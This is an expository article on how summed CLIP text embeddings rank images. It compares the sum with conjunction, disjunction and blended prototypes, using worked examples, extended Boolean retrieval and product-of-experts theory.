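# Adding concept embeddings in CLIP: does the sum find images with both concepts, either concept, or a blend?

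## How CLIP scores images, and what AND, OR and a blend would mean

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" point in similar directions. It scores how well an image matches a text by the angle between their vectors. People use CLIP to search picture collections with ordinary words and to sort pictures into categories for which they have no labelled training examples.

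A user can encode "a photo of an umbrella" and "a photo of a dog", add the two vectors, and search with the sum. The search might return pictures that contain both an umbrella and a dog, pictures that contain at least one of them, or pictures that look like a mixture of the two.

### Two encoders and one number

CLIP consists of two neural networks that work separately. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built eight versions with different image encoders. For text they used a Transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models. The last step on each side is a linear map into the shared space, after which the model divides the vector by its own length. Every image embedding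 $v$ and every text embedding $t$ therefore has length 1, and their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,T) = v_I \cdot t_T = \cos\theta$$

This number is the similarity score. It can range from −1 to 1, but real scores fall in a much narrower range. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed grading image captions with CLIP, found no negative scores in four collections of captions. Scores usually fell between about 0 and 0.4, according to a footnote in that paper that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes. So a score of 0.3 is high, and differences of a few hundredths matter.

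A model built this way is a dual encoder. Google's ALIGN, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) described in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, has the same design, and so do the later SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The design is popular because searching with it takes little computation. A search engine can embed each image once and store the vectors, and a new query then needs only one pass through the text encoder and one dot product per image. Models that process image and text together are orders of magnitude slower, as Jia and colleagues point out, and impractical for searching large collections.

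Because each image is encoded as a fixed vector before a query arrives, the image can't be re-examined for something the query mentions, such as a dog in the corner. Anyone who wants to combine two concepts has to do it in the wording of the text, in the text vectors, or in the scores afterwards.

### Contrastive training

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried a model that predicted the words of each caption, found it slow to learn, and switched to an easier task: given a batch of images and a batch of captions, work out which caption belongs to which image. A batch held 32,768 pairs. With $N$ pairs there are $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real, and training raises the similarity scores of the real ones and lowers the scores of the other $N^2-N$. For the image-to-text direction the loss is

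$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\lambda\, v_i\cdot t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\lambda\, v_i\cdot t_j)}$$

The text-to-image loss is its mirror image, with one caption set against all the images in the batch. CLIP averages the two.

The fraction inside the logarithm is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The factor $\lambda$ is the logit scale. Without it the softmax would be nearly flat, because cosines between 0 and 0.4 have exponentials of similar size. The model learns $\lambda$ with its other parameters. CLIP's training procedure starts it at about 14 (given in the paper as its inverse, a temperature of 0.07) and caps it at 100 to keep training stable. In the configuration that Jia and colleagues used to compare variants of ALIGN, the temperature settled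 at about 1/64, a logit scale of 64.

CLIP's loss only compares one whole caption with one whole image at a time. Training never adds two text vectors or rewards the model for treating their sum as "and" or "or", so the way a summed query behaves is a by-product.

### Search and classification

The two halves of the loss correspond to two ways of using the trained model. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, write them side by side. With the logit scale made explicit, they are

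$$p(T\mid I)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\, s(I,T))}{\sum_{T'}\exp(\lambda\, s(I,T'))}\qquad\qquad p(I\mid T)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\, s(I,T))}{\sum_{I'}\exp(\lambda\, s(I',T))}$$

The left side shows classification, with one image, many candidate labels, and a sum over the labels. The right side shows search, with one query and many images.

A search engine can skip the softmax and sort images by cosine similarity. The denominator is the same for every image in the collection and $\lambda$ is positive, so neither changes the order of the results.

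In classification, the labels' probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so a higher probability for one label means less for the others. Suppose a photograph of a woman with an umbrella walking a dog scores 0.27 with "a photo of an umbrella", 0.24 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.15 with "a photo of a bicycle". These numbers are invented but realistic in size. With a logit scale of 100, the umbrella gets a probability of about 95 percent, the dog about 5 percent and the bicycle almost nothing. With a logit scale of 1, the same scores would give 35, 34 and 31 percent. The 5 percent is the dog text's probability of being the caption if exactly one of the three texts is, so it doesn't mean that the picture probably lacks a dog. The three probabilities would add up to 100 percent even for a photograph of an empty beach, which none of the labels describes.

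The method works well for single concepts. Radford and colleagues turned class names into captions such as "A photo of a {label}." and picked the most probable caption for each image. Their best model correctly classified 76.2 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

A combined vector can serve as a search query or as a class label, and doing well as one does not guarantee doing well as the other. As a query, umbrella-plus-dog has to rank the right images ahead of the wrong ones. As a label, it has to score higher than the other labels, which may include plain "umbrella" and plain "dog", on the right images.

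### Three readings of "umbrella plus dog"

To tell what a combined query does, we need to know what is in the images. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, use human annotations of the objects in each image to divide a collection into four groups for any pair of concepts: images with both concepts, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each reading of the combined query implies how these groups should rank.

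| Reading | Umbrella and dog | Umbrella only | Dog only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (AND) | first | below | below | below |
| Disjunction (OR) | first, tied | first, tied | first, tied | below |
| Blended prototype | depends on looks | depends on looks | depends on looks | depends on looks |

Under AND, every image with both an umbrella and a dog must rank above every image that lacks either. Alshehri and colleagues state the condition in nearly the same way. AND doesn't specify how to order images with only an umbrella, only a dog, or neither, although once the full matches run out, most users would presumably rather see images with one of the two than images with neither.

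Inclusive OR means that a picture contains an umbrella, a dog or both. All three of these groups should score above "neither". OR treats the three groups equally, so a picture with both objects should score no higher than a picture with only one.

A single ranking can largely satisfy both AND and OR. If it lists all the images with both objects first, then the images with one object, then the rest, it fully meets AND's condition and also places every image that satisfies OR above every image that does not. It departs from OR only by ranking images with both objects above images with one, which OR treats as equal. So a higher average score for images with both objects than for images with one proves little. A better test compares a sharp close-up of an open umbrella, with no dog, to a crowded street scene containing a small umbrella and a small dog. AND requires the street scene to score higher.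 If the close-up scores higher, a strong match on one concept has made up for the absence of the other.

A blended prototype is a point between the two concepts. It scores images by how closely they resemble a mixture of the two, rather than by which objects are present. High-scoring images might include an umbrella with floppy ears and a snout printed on it, or a poodle clipped into the shape of a canopy. An annotator would probably label the first "umbrella only" and the second "dog only", but a query that acts as a blend could rank either of them above an ordinary photograph of someone holding an umbrella and a leash.

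There is some evidence that points between CLIP embeddings correspond to mixtures. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) trained a decoder to generate images from CLIP image embeddings. They rotated from one image's embedding to another's and decoded points along the way. The resulting images blended the content and style of both originals. The halfway point of such a rotation has the same direction as the sum of the two vectors, so the experiment is directly relevant to addition.

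The experiment doesn't settle the question for text queries, though. The decoder can draw a new picture for any point it receives, but a search engine can only return existing images, and the one nearest a halfway point may be a plain photograph of two objects. The experiment also used image embeddings, which are not interchangeable with text embeddings. When Ramesh and colleagues fed text embeddings straight into a decoder trained on image embeddings, the results were reasonable but clearly worse than when a second model first converted the caption into an image embedding. The FID scores, which measure the distance between generated and real images, were 16.55 and 7.99 respectively (lower is better).

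### Where the question came from

The idea of adding words to pictures is older than CLIP. Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel (2014), in *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models*, took the embedding of a photograph of a blue car, subtracted the vector for "blue", added the vector for "red", and found photographs of red cars nearby. In their model there was a simple reason for this. The vector for a phrase was the sum of its word vectors, and training pulled that sum towards matching images, so that

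$$w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{car}} \approx v_{\text{blue car}} \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{car}} \approx v_{\text{red car}}$$

Subtracting the first relation from the second gives the red car from the blue one. The effect largely disappeared when a recurrent network that read the sentence word by word replaced the sum, even though that network was much better at ordinary image search. The 2014 derivation does not carry over to CLIP, because CLIP's text encoder does not sum word vectors either. As Trager and colleagues note, all the words of a text jointly shape its embedding in a contextual encoder like CLIP's.

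Jia and colleagues nevertheless showed in 2021 that such arithmetic gives striking results with ALIGN, a large dual encoder. They built a search engine over 160 million images that ALIGN had not seen in training, added the embedding of a text to the embedding of a query image, and retrieved the images closest to the result. They scaled both vectors to length 1 before adding them and preferred to give the text twice the weight of the image, though equal weights also worked well. Adding "Australia" to a picture of a panda retrieved what they call the Australian equivalent of pandas. Adding "beige" to a picture of black shoes retrieved the same style of shoe in beige, and subtracting a text could remove an object from a scene.

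The paper presents these attractive results as successes, but they are not conjunctions in any plain sense. They look more like blends, or like edits of the first concept by the second. A strict AND of the panda picture and "Australia" would return pandas in Australia. An AND of "beige" and everything in the shoe picture would have to keep the original black, but beige replaced it. The examples were chosen for display, and the paper does not count how often a search returned images with both concepts, one, or neither.

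The other well-known demonstration, *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), comes from image generation. It used CLIP to steer VQGAN, a separate network that produces images. The program started from noise and adjusted the picture over 400 steps to move its CLIP embedding closer to the prompt's. Users often wanted to apply several prompts at once, and the authors called their solution "prompt addition". Adding "A watercolor painting" and "A baseball game" gave a picture quite similar to the one for "A watercolor painting of a baseball game", and adding a charcoal drawing and a farm worked the same way.

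The caption to these pictures describes addition in the latent space, but the program never added the text embeddings. It measured the distance from the picture to each prompt separately and averaged the two losses. With a plain cosine loss, this would have been equivalent to using the summed vector. Crowson and colleagues instead used the squared angle, which pulls the picture somewhat harder towards whichever prompt it matches less well. Per unit of cosine, the pull is only about a tenth stronger at a score of 0.1 than at 0.3.

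The paper's examples have a larger limitation as evidence about AND, OR and blends, because each pairs a style with a subject. A baseball game in watercolour satisfies both prompts, and it is also what a blend of "watercolour" and "baseball game" would look like, so AND and the blend predict the same picture. They predict different pictures when the prompts name two objects, such as an umbrella and a dog. A detailed analysis of compositionality is outside the paper's stated scope.

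## How a summed query ranks images

Call the text embeddings of "a photo of an umbrella" and "a photo of a dog" $a$ and $b$. Dot products distribute over addition, so an image with embedding $v$ scores

$$v\cdot(a+b)=v\cdot a+v\cdot b=s_A+s_B$$

where $s_A$ is its similarity score with the umbrella text and $s_B$ its score with the dog text. A summed query ranks images by the total of two ordinary scores. A person could run the umbrella search and the dog search separately, add up each image's two scores, and end up with the same list. Adding the vectors first saves a dot product per image, but it brings in no information about how umbrellas and dogs appear together. Trager and colleagues point out what the identity saves when labels have several parts: with ten colours and twenty objects, an image needs 30 comparisons instead of 200.

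Averaging the two vectors instead of adding them halves every score and leaves the order alone. So does scaling the sum back to length 1. The length of the sum is

$$\|a+b\|=\sqrt{2+2\,a\cdot b}$$

which comes to about 1.90 if the two texts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. Every image's total gets divided by the same 1.90. The rescaled vector points halfway between the two texts, which is where a blended prototype would sit. Ranking images by their closeness to that halfway point and ranking them by the total of two scores are the same computation.

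### Four photographs

Take four photographs with these invented scores:

| Photograph | Umbrella | Dog | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: a street scene with a small umbrella and a small dog | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Umbrella only: a striking close-up | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Dog only | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Neither: an empty beach | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

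The sum ranks the umbrella close-up first, at 0.48 to the street scene's 0.47, because the close-up scores 0.09 higher on "umbrella" and only 0.08 lower on "dog". The sum is therefore a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score on one concept can make up for a low score on the other. The minimum ranks each image by its weaker match, so a strong umbrella match can't make up for a missing dog, and the street scene comes first. The maximum ranks each image by its stronger match and puts the street scene third, behind both single-object pictures.

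In this example, the sum fails as an AND but works as an OR with a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.40 on the sum returns the three images that show an umbrella, a dog or both, and leaves out the beach. No cut-off on the sum returns only the street scene, because any cut-off low enough to include it also includes the close-up. A cut-off of 0.20 on the minimum returns only the street scene.

For any two numbers, the sum equals the minimum plus the maximum. The summed query therefore gives equal weight to the weaker match, which matters for AND, and the stronger match, which matters for OR. It also gives high scores to images that blend the two concepts. An umbrella printed with a dog's face might score 0.28 and 0.21, for a total of 0.49, and rank first. Ranking by the minimum would place it below the street scene.

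### When the total separates the groups

If CLIP scored every image 1 for a concept it shows and 0 for a concept it lacks, the sum would count concepts. The street scene would get 2, the two single-object pictures 1 each, and the beach 0. A cut-off of 2 would select images with both concepts (AND), and a cut-off of 1 would select images with at least one (OR). With five concepts, a cut-off of 3 would select images with at least three of the five. Text search has a similar method called quorum-level search. *On the Relationship Between Theoretical Retrieval Models* (Salton, 1988) describes it as starting with AND queries and relaxing them until they return the desired number of documents.

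Real scores differ among images that all show an umbrella, and this variation blurs the count. The sum is certain to rank every image with both objects above every image with only an umbrella if

$$\underbrace{\min_{\text{dog}} s_B-\max_{\text{no dog}} s_B}_{\text{gap on "dog"}}\;>\;\underbrace{\max_{\text{umbrella}} s_A-\min_{\text{umbrella}} s_A}_{\text{spread on "umbrella"}}$$

The sum is guaranteed to rank pictures with both a dog and an umbrella above umbrella-only pictures only if a dog's presence raises the dog score by more than umbrella scores vary from one umbrella picture to another. In the four photographs, a dog raises the dog score by 0.08 and umbrella scores vary by 0.09, so the guarantee narrowly fails. AND also requires the same condition with the two concepts swapped, so that dog-only pictures rank below pictures with both.

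For OR, every umbrella-only image must outrank every image with neither object, which is certain if the gap on "umbrella" exceeds the spread of dog scores among images without dogs. Here the gap is 0.10 and the spread is 0.03. A summed query tends to do better at OR than at AND when scores are similar among images without a concept but vary among images with it. Ranking by the minimum of the two scores has a weaker requirement than summing. It achieves AND whenever one threshold separates presence from absence for both concepts, however much the scores vary above it.

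### Spread and weights

When two concept vectors are added with equal weights, the concept whose scores vary more across the collection has more influence on the ranking. Suppose umbrella scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, dog scores have one of 0.02, and the two are uncorrelated. Umbrella scores then account for 90 percent of the variance of the total. The total correlates at 0.95 with the umbrella score and at only 0.32 with the dog score, so the ranking is close to that of a search for umbrellas alone. How much a concept's scores vary depends on the collection as well as the concept. In an album where every picture shows the owner's dog, dog scores may hardly vary, so the ranking would depend mostly on the umbrella scores.

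Shifting all of a concept's scores by the same amount doesn't change the order of the sums. If every dog score in the table fell by 0.10, every total would fall by 0.10 too. But the same shift can change the order of the minimums. The dog-only picture would then have a minimum of 0.14 and the street scene 0.13, so the AND rule would put the wrong picture first. The two sets of scores therefore have to be on a common scale before the minimum is used.

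A weighted query $\alpha a+\beta b$, like those Jia and colleagues used with ALIGN, gives each image the score $\alpha s_A+\beta s_B$. Dividing each concept's scores by their standard deviation before adding them is equivalent to using the weights $1/\sigma_A$ and $1/\sigma_B$. If the text vectors have unequal lengths, the longer one gets more weight.

Weighting the concepts can fix the ranking in this example. If "umbrella" has weight 1, any weight on "dog" between 1.125 and 2.5 puts the street scene first. But no weight works if there is also a fifth photograph, a close-up of a dog that scores 0.14 on "umbrella" and 0.33 on "dog". The weight on "dog" would have to be above 1.125 for the street scene to beat the umbrella close-up, and below 1 for it to beat the dog close-up. Ranking by the lower of each photograph's two scores still puts the street scene first, with 0.23 against 0.15 and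 0.14 for the close-ups.

### The component that all texts share

Text embeddings point in some directions more than others. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that in text-only models, the average embedding of a large, varied collection of texts is far from zero. This average differs between models but hardly changes with the language or the prompt. In CLIP, text embeddings cluster in one region of the space and image embeddings in another, a separation called the modality gap.

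Write $m$ for the average text embedding, and split each text into $m$ and a remainder, $a=m+a'$ and $b=m+b'$. The summed query then gives

$$v\cdot(a+b)=2\,v\cdot m+v\cdot a'+v\cdot b'$$

The term $2\,v\cdot m$ favours images that match text in general, whether or not they show umbrellas or dogs. It differs from image to image, so removing it can change a search ranking. Suppose the street scene scores 0.15 with $m$ and the umbrella close-up 0.17. Without the shared component, their totals become 0.17 and 0.14, and the street scene moves into first place. If the two scores with $m$ were swapped, the totals would be 0.13 and 0.18, and the close-up's lead would grow. Subtracting the mean, known as centring, removes a bias unrelated to the query, but it doesn't turn the sum into AND.

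The shared component also makes up a larger share of a sum than of a single text embedding. Suppose any two text embeddings have a cosine of 0.7 purely because of $m$, and their remainders are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. Then $m$ accounts for 70 percent of the squared length of one embedding. Adding two embeddings raises this to 82 percent, because the shared parts point the same way and the remainders do not. Adding five raises it to 92 percent, which makes the query rather generic.

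Some search systems routinely centre their embeddings. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, use images of a concept to explain the decisions of vision models. To find those images, they subtract the mean embedding of a large set of words from the concept's text embedding and take the 50 closest images. They warn that, depending on the model, this step can be unnecessary or even add noise. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) uses separate means for queries, text documents and images, because queries are shorter than documents and worded differently. In a search for particular garments, Trager and colleagues added the average image embedding of a garment to a text query. Subtracting the average for the garment's general category (such as all shirts) raised their ranking score from 22.1 to 37.0 out of 100.

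Tokas and colleagues also make their concept vectors perpendicular to one another, since a model can give overlapping vectors to concepts such as "baldness" and "male". For two vectors of equal length, this does not help a summed query keep the concepts apart, because the method pushes the vectors apart symmetrically and leaves the direction of their sum unchanged.

### The same operations on class labels

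Now suppose CLIP classifies one image, and each candidate label is a sum of two texts, such as umbrella plus dog or bicycle plus cat. Subtracting the mean $m$ from every text lowers every label's score by the same $2\,v\cdot m$, so the top label and the softmax probabilities stay the same. For this reason, Trager and colleagues leave the mean in their label vectors.

Normalising summed labels, by contrast, can change which label wins. Suppose an image's cosine similarities to "umbrella" and "dog" add up to 0.47, and so do its similarities to "umbrella" and "parasol". If the first pair of texts has a cosine of 0.70 and the second a cosine of 0.95, the summed embeddings have lengths of 1.84 and 1.97. Dividing by these lengths gives scores of 0.255 and 0.238. At a logit scale of 100, the less similar pair, which was tied before normalisation, is now favoured by more than five to one.

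| Operation | Search: one query, many images | Classification: one image, many summed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean text embedding from every text | can change the order | no change if labels stay unnormalised |
| Scale each sum to length 1 | no change | can change the winner |
| Subtract the mean image embedding from every image | no change if images stay unnormalised | can change the winner |

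The last row follows from an analysis by Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*. They studied a correction that narrows the modality gap by shifting all image embeddings one way and all text embeddings the other. If $g$ is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, the new score is

$$(v-\alpha g)\cdot(t+\alpha g)=v\cdot t+\alpha\,v\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t-\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

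When one image is compared with many labels $t$, only the third term adds a new difference between the labels, and that term comes from moving the images. When many images are ranked for one query, the new difference between images comes only from the second term, which results from moving the texts. Sato and colleagues scaled the shifted vectors back to length 1 in their experiments, so the cancellation was not exact. The third term still tracked fairly well how many images the corrected model assigned to each class, with an average correlation of 0.74 across ten image datasets.

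The cancellation also fails when a summed label competes with single ones, because "umbrella plus dog" contains $m$ twice and "umbrella" contains it once. If an image has positive scores for both single labels, as the beach does, the unnormalised sum beats both because it adds the two scores. An average has the opposite problem, since it can never exceed the higher of the two single scores.

Scaling the sum to length 1 gives something in between. If the two texts have a cosine of 0.8, the combined label scores higher than both single labels when the lower single-label score is at least about 90 percent of the higher one. The combined label therefore scores highest for the street scene (0.248, against 0.24 for "umbrella"), while the two single-object pictures correctly score highest on their own labels. It also scores highest for the empty beach, whose two single-label scores are equally low,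 so it works as AND only for images that show at least one of the objects.

### A dial between the sum and strict logic

Text search faced the choice between sums and strict logic decades before CLIP. A classical Boolean search for five terms joined by AND rejects a document that contains four of them as firmly as one that contains none. With OR, a document that contains all five gets no preference over a document with one. In 1983 Gerard Salton, Edward Fox and Harry Wu proposed the extended Boolean model, which softens both operators with a single parameter $p$. Salton and Voorhees (1985), in *Automatic Assignment of Soft Boolean Operators*, restate its formulas. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$, between 0 and 1, measure how important each term is in a document, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the weights of the terms in the query. Then

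$$\text{OR}_p=\left(\frac{w_A^p d_A^p+w_B^p d_B^p}{w_A^p+w_B^p}\right)^{1/p}$$

$$\text{AND}_p=1-\left(\frac{w_A^p(1-d_A)^p+w_B^p(1-d_B)^p}{w_A^p+w_B^p}\right)^{1/p}$$

In *Extended Boolean Models*, Fox, Betrabet and colleagues explain these formulas as distances. Each document is a point with coordinates $(d_A,d_B)$. An OR query ranks documents higher the further they are from $(0,0)$, where both terms are absent, and an AND query ranks them higher the closer they are to $(1,1)$. The parameter $p$ determines how distance is measured, and $p=2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance.

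At $p=1$ with equal weights, the AND and OR formulas both reduce to $(d_A+d_B)/2$, so they rank documents exactly as a plain sum would. As $p$ grows to infinity, OR approaches the maximum of $d_A$ and $d_B$, and AND approaches the minimum.

To apply the formulas to CLIP, similarity scores have to be stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1. If 0.10 becomes 0 and 0.35 becomes 1, the four photographs get these values:

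| Photograph | $p=1$ (AND = OR) | AND, $p=2$ | AND, $p=\infty$ | OR, $p=2$ | OR, $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Umbrella only | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Dog only | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Under AND, the street scene overtakes the umbrella close-up once $p$ passes about 1.12, a small departure from the sum at $p=1$. Above $p=1$, no single query vector can reproduce the rule for all images, because a dot product with $v$ is always linear in $v$. A search engine therefore has to compute the two scores separately and then combine them.

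Fox and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, the mixed min and max model. For AND, it scores a document as $C\cdot\min+(1-C)\cdot\max$. With two concepts, $C=0.5$ gives half the sum and $C=1$ gives the minimum. In the four photographs, the rule ranks the street scene first for any $C$ above 0.53, with no need to stretch the raw CLIP scores. In text search, $C$ between 0.5 and 0.8 usually worked best, so the best AND was often closer to a sum than to a strict minimum.

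Salton and Voorhees found much the same when they compared settings on four document collections. On Medlars, a collection of 1,033 biomedical documents, they measured average precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, averaged over several points in the search). It was 0.19 for strict Boolean logic, 0.22 for the minimum and maximum with weighted terms, 0.51 for $p=2$ and 0.54 for the plain sum ($p=1$). The sum was the best uniform setting on three of the four collections and slightly behind $p=1.5$ on the fourth. Combining a stricter AND ($p=2.5$) with OR at $p=1$ improved slightly on the sum in three collections.

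Salton and Voorhees measured whether a document was relevant to a request, and a relevant document need not contain every word of the query, so these results do not show that a sum is good at AND. One document about a technical information system with remote consoles was relevant to a request about remote stations in information retrieval, although the word "retrieval" did not appear in its title or abstract. Strict logic ranked it 917th out of 1,460, and the plain sum ranked it third. An image search for both an umbrella and a dog requires both objects to be present, but a sum can still help when CLIP gives a low score to a small dog that is really there. Ranking by the minimum of the two scores pushes that picture down the list, while a sum lets the umbrella's score make up for the error.

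## When adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities

CLIP turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and exponentials turn sums into products. For the summed query $a+b$ and an image with embedding $v$,

$$\exp\big(\lambda\,v\cdot(a+b)\big)=\exp(\lambda\,v\cdot a)\cdot\exp(\lambda\,v\cdot b)$$

Each factor on the right is the numerator of an ordinary search probability, $p(I\mid A)$ for the umbrella text and $p(I\mid B)$ for the dog text. The denominators don't affect the ranking, so a summed query ranks images in the same order as the product of the two probabilities.

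Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, called a model of this kind a product of experts. It multiplies the outputs $f_m$ of several models and rescales the result so that it sums to 1 over all possible data items:

$$p(d)=\frac{\prod_m f_m(d)}{\sum_{c}\prod_m f_m(c)}$$

The outputs must be positive but don't have to be probabilities, so CLIP's exponentials qualify. Hinton contrasted the product with a mixture, which takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities. A product can be much sharper than any of the individual models, because each model can constrain a different aspect of the data. For handwritten digits, one low-resolution model can constrain the overall shape while others constrain small patches to contain pieces of pen stroke.

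With a logit scale of 100, the four photographs from the previous section get these search probabilities:

| Photograph | Umbrella search | Dog search | Product, rescaled | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01% | 1.8% | 26.9% | 0.9% |
| Umbrella only | 99.99% | under 0.01% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Dog only | under 0.01% | 98.2% | 0.07% | 49.1% |
| Neither | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

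The street scene with both objects gets less than 2 percent in either search, but 27 percent from the product. The mixture gives it less than 1 percent and splits almost all the probability between the two single-object pictures. So multiplying favours agreement between the two searches, but it still ranks the umbrella close-up first, as the sum did.

### The AND argument from word vectors

The idea that a sum acts as AND predates CLIP. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov et al., 2013) studied the Skip-gram model, which learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. A word's vector determines, through a softmax, how probable each context word is, so adding two word vectors multiplies their context distributions. The paper explains that "the product works here as the AND function", because a context word gets a high probability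 only if both vectors make it probable. For example, if "Volga River" often appears in sentences with "Russian" and "river", the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" should be close to the vector for "Volga River".

The paper lists the four nearest entries to several sums. For "Vietnam" plus "capital", the first is Hanoi. For "Czech" plus "currency", the first two are names for the Czech currency, followed by the Polish zloty and CTK, the Czech news agency, which each match only one of the words. For "Russian" plus "river", the entries are, in order, Moscow, Volga River, "upriver" and "Russia". This mix of full matches and strong matches on one word is what one would expect from a compensatory rule, but a handful of examples is little evidence of how often it occurs.

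The argument is more direct in CLIP, where images take the place of context words. Mikolov and colleagues had to look for a third word whose vector resembled the sum, whereas a CLIP search ranks the images themselves by the product of the probabilities.

### When addition is exact

Trager and colleagues worked out what must hold for the embeddings of joint prompts to be sums. They start with factors, such as colour and object, and a text for every combination: "a red car", "a red house", "a blue car", "a blue house". The embeddings are decomposable if there is one vector for each colour and one for each object such that

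$$u_{(\text{colour},\,\text{object})}=u_{\text{colour}}+u_{\text{object}}$$

for every combination. Their Proposition 7 assumes that the image embeddings span the whole space, meaning that they don't all lie in some lower-dimensional part of it. Under that assumption, the embeddings are decomposable if and only if the model's joint probability of a text and an image $I$ has the form

$$p(\text{text},I)=q_0(I)\;q_1(\text{colour},I)\;q_2(\text{object},I)$$

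Corollary 8 puts this in terms of conditional independence. The embeddings are decomposable exactly when, for every image,

$$p(\text{colour},\text{object}\mid I)=p(\text{colour}\mid I)\;p(\text{object}\mid I)$$

These are the probabilities the model assigns to the listed combinations. Suppose that for one photograph they are 56 percent for "red car", 24 percent for "red house", 14 percent for "blue car" and 6 percent for "blue house". Red is four times as probable as blue with either object, so colour and object are independent for this photograph.

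The proof works because the model's log probability of a text-image pair is a dot product plus a constant. If a joint text's vector is a sum of one vector per factor, its dot product with an image is the sum of those vectors' dot products with it, so the probabilities multiply. Conversely, if the probabilities factor for every image, each joint text has the same dot product with every image as some sum of one vector per factor. If the image vectors span the space, the joint text's vector must equal that sum.

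The theorem shows only that suitable vectors exist, not that encoding the text "red" separately gives the right colour vector. The vectors also aren't unique, since adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every object leaves all the sums unchanged. The theorem also assumes that each factor takes one value at a time, so a picture is either red or blue. To cover whether a picture contains umbrellas and dogs, the factors would have to be "umbrella or no umbrella" and "dog or no dog", with a text for each of the four combinations.

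When independence fails, the sum leaves something out. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, split each embedding into an average, a part for each factor, and interaction parts that depend on several factors at once. Take the colours green and red and the objects house and bike. The interaction part of "green house", which can also suggest a glass building for plants, is

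$$\tfrac14\big(u_{\text{green house}}-u_{\text{green bike}}-u_{\text{red house}}+u_{\text{red bike}}\big)$$

The joint prompt's score equals the best sum's score plus the dot product of the image embedding with the interaction part. If the image embedding is perpendicular to the interaction part, the two scores are equal, and colour and object are independent for that image. If this holds for enough image embeddings to span the space, the interaction part must be zero.

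### Weaker conditions for getting the label right

Exact independence is a strong assumption, and classification does not always require it. In Proposition 9, Trager and colleagues show that if the most probable value of each factor stays the same whatever values the other factors take, replacing the embeddings with their closest decomposable approximations does not change the top label.

Their example uses texts of the form "a photo of a [object] in [context]", with two objects and two contexts. Suppose the objects are a dog and a cat, the contexts are a beach and a kitchen, and one photograph gets probabilities of 60 percent for the dog on the beach, 12 percent for the cat on the beach, 20 percent for the dog in the kitchen and 8 percent for the cat in the kitchen. Object and context are not independent, because the odds of dog against cat are 5 to 1 on the beach and 2.5 to 1 in the kitchen.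 But the dog is more probable in both places and the beach is more probable with both animals, which is enough for the sum to pick "dog on the beach".

The second half of the proposition applies when the full ranking of a factor's values never depends on the other factors, for images spread over the entire unit sphere. The embeddings must then be exactly decomposable. CLIP's image embeddings cluster in one region, so real images can satisfy the ranking condition even if the embeddings are not exact sums. The first half guarantees only the best label for a given image, not the order of images in a search, where an error in one image's score can move it past another.

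### Why the product does not act as a strict AND

A product acts as AND only if a missing concept can rule out an image. In the abstract of an earlier technical report with the same title, Hinton (2000) writes that data that satisfy one constraint but violate others "will be ruled out by their low probability" under the other experts. This works if no expert can make up for that low probability. CLIP's exponential factors can, because they have no ceiling within the range of real scores. Moving from the street scene to the umbrella close-up multiplies the umbrella factor by $e^9$, or about 8,100, and divides the dog factor by $e^8$, or about 3,000, so the product increases by a factor of about 2.7.

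The geometry of the product also explains why it can look like a blend. Since image and text embeddings have length 1,

$$\exp(\lambda\,v\cdot a)=e^{\lambda}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|v-a\|^2\big)$$

This is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the text $a$, equally wide in all directions and for all texts. Multiplying the Gaussians around $a$ and $b$ gives a single, narrower one centred at their midpoint, $(a+b)/2$. Hinton's experts could have different shapes, so their product could pick out an intersection instead of a midpoint. In one of his demonstrations, 15 experts learned a pattern of tight clusters, and each cluster lay where two long, thin Gaussians crossed.

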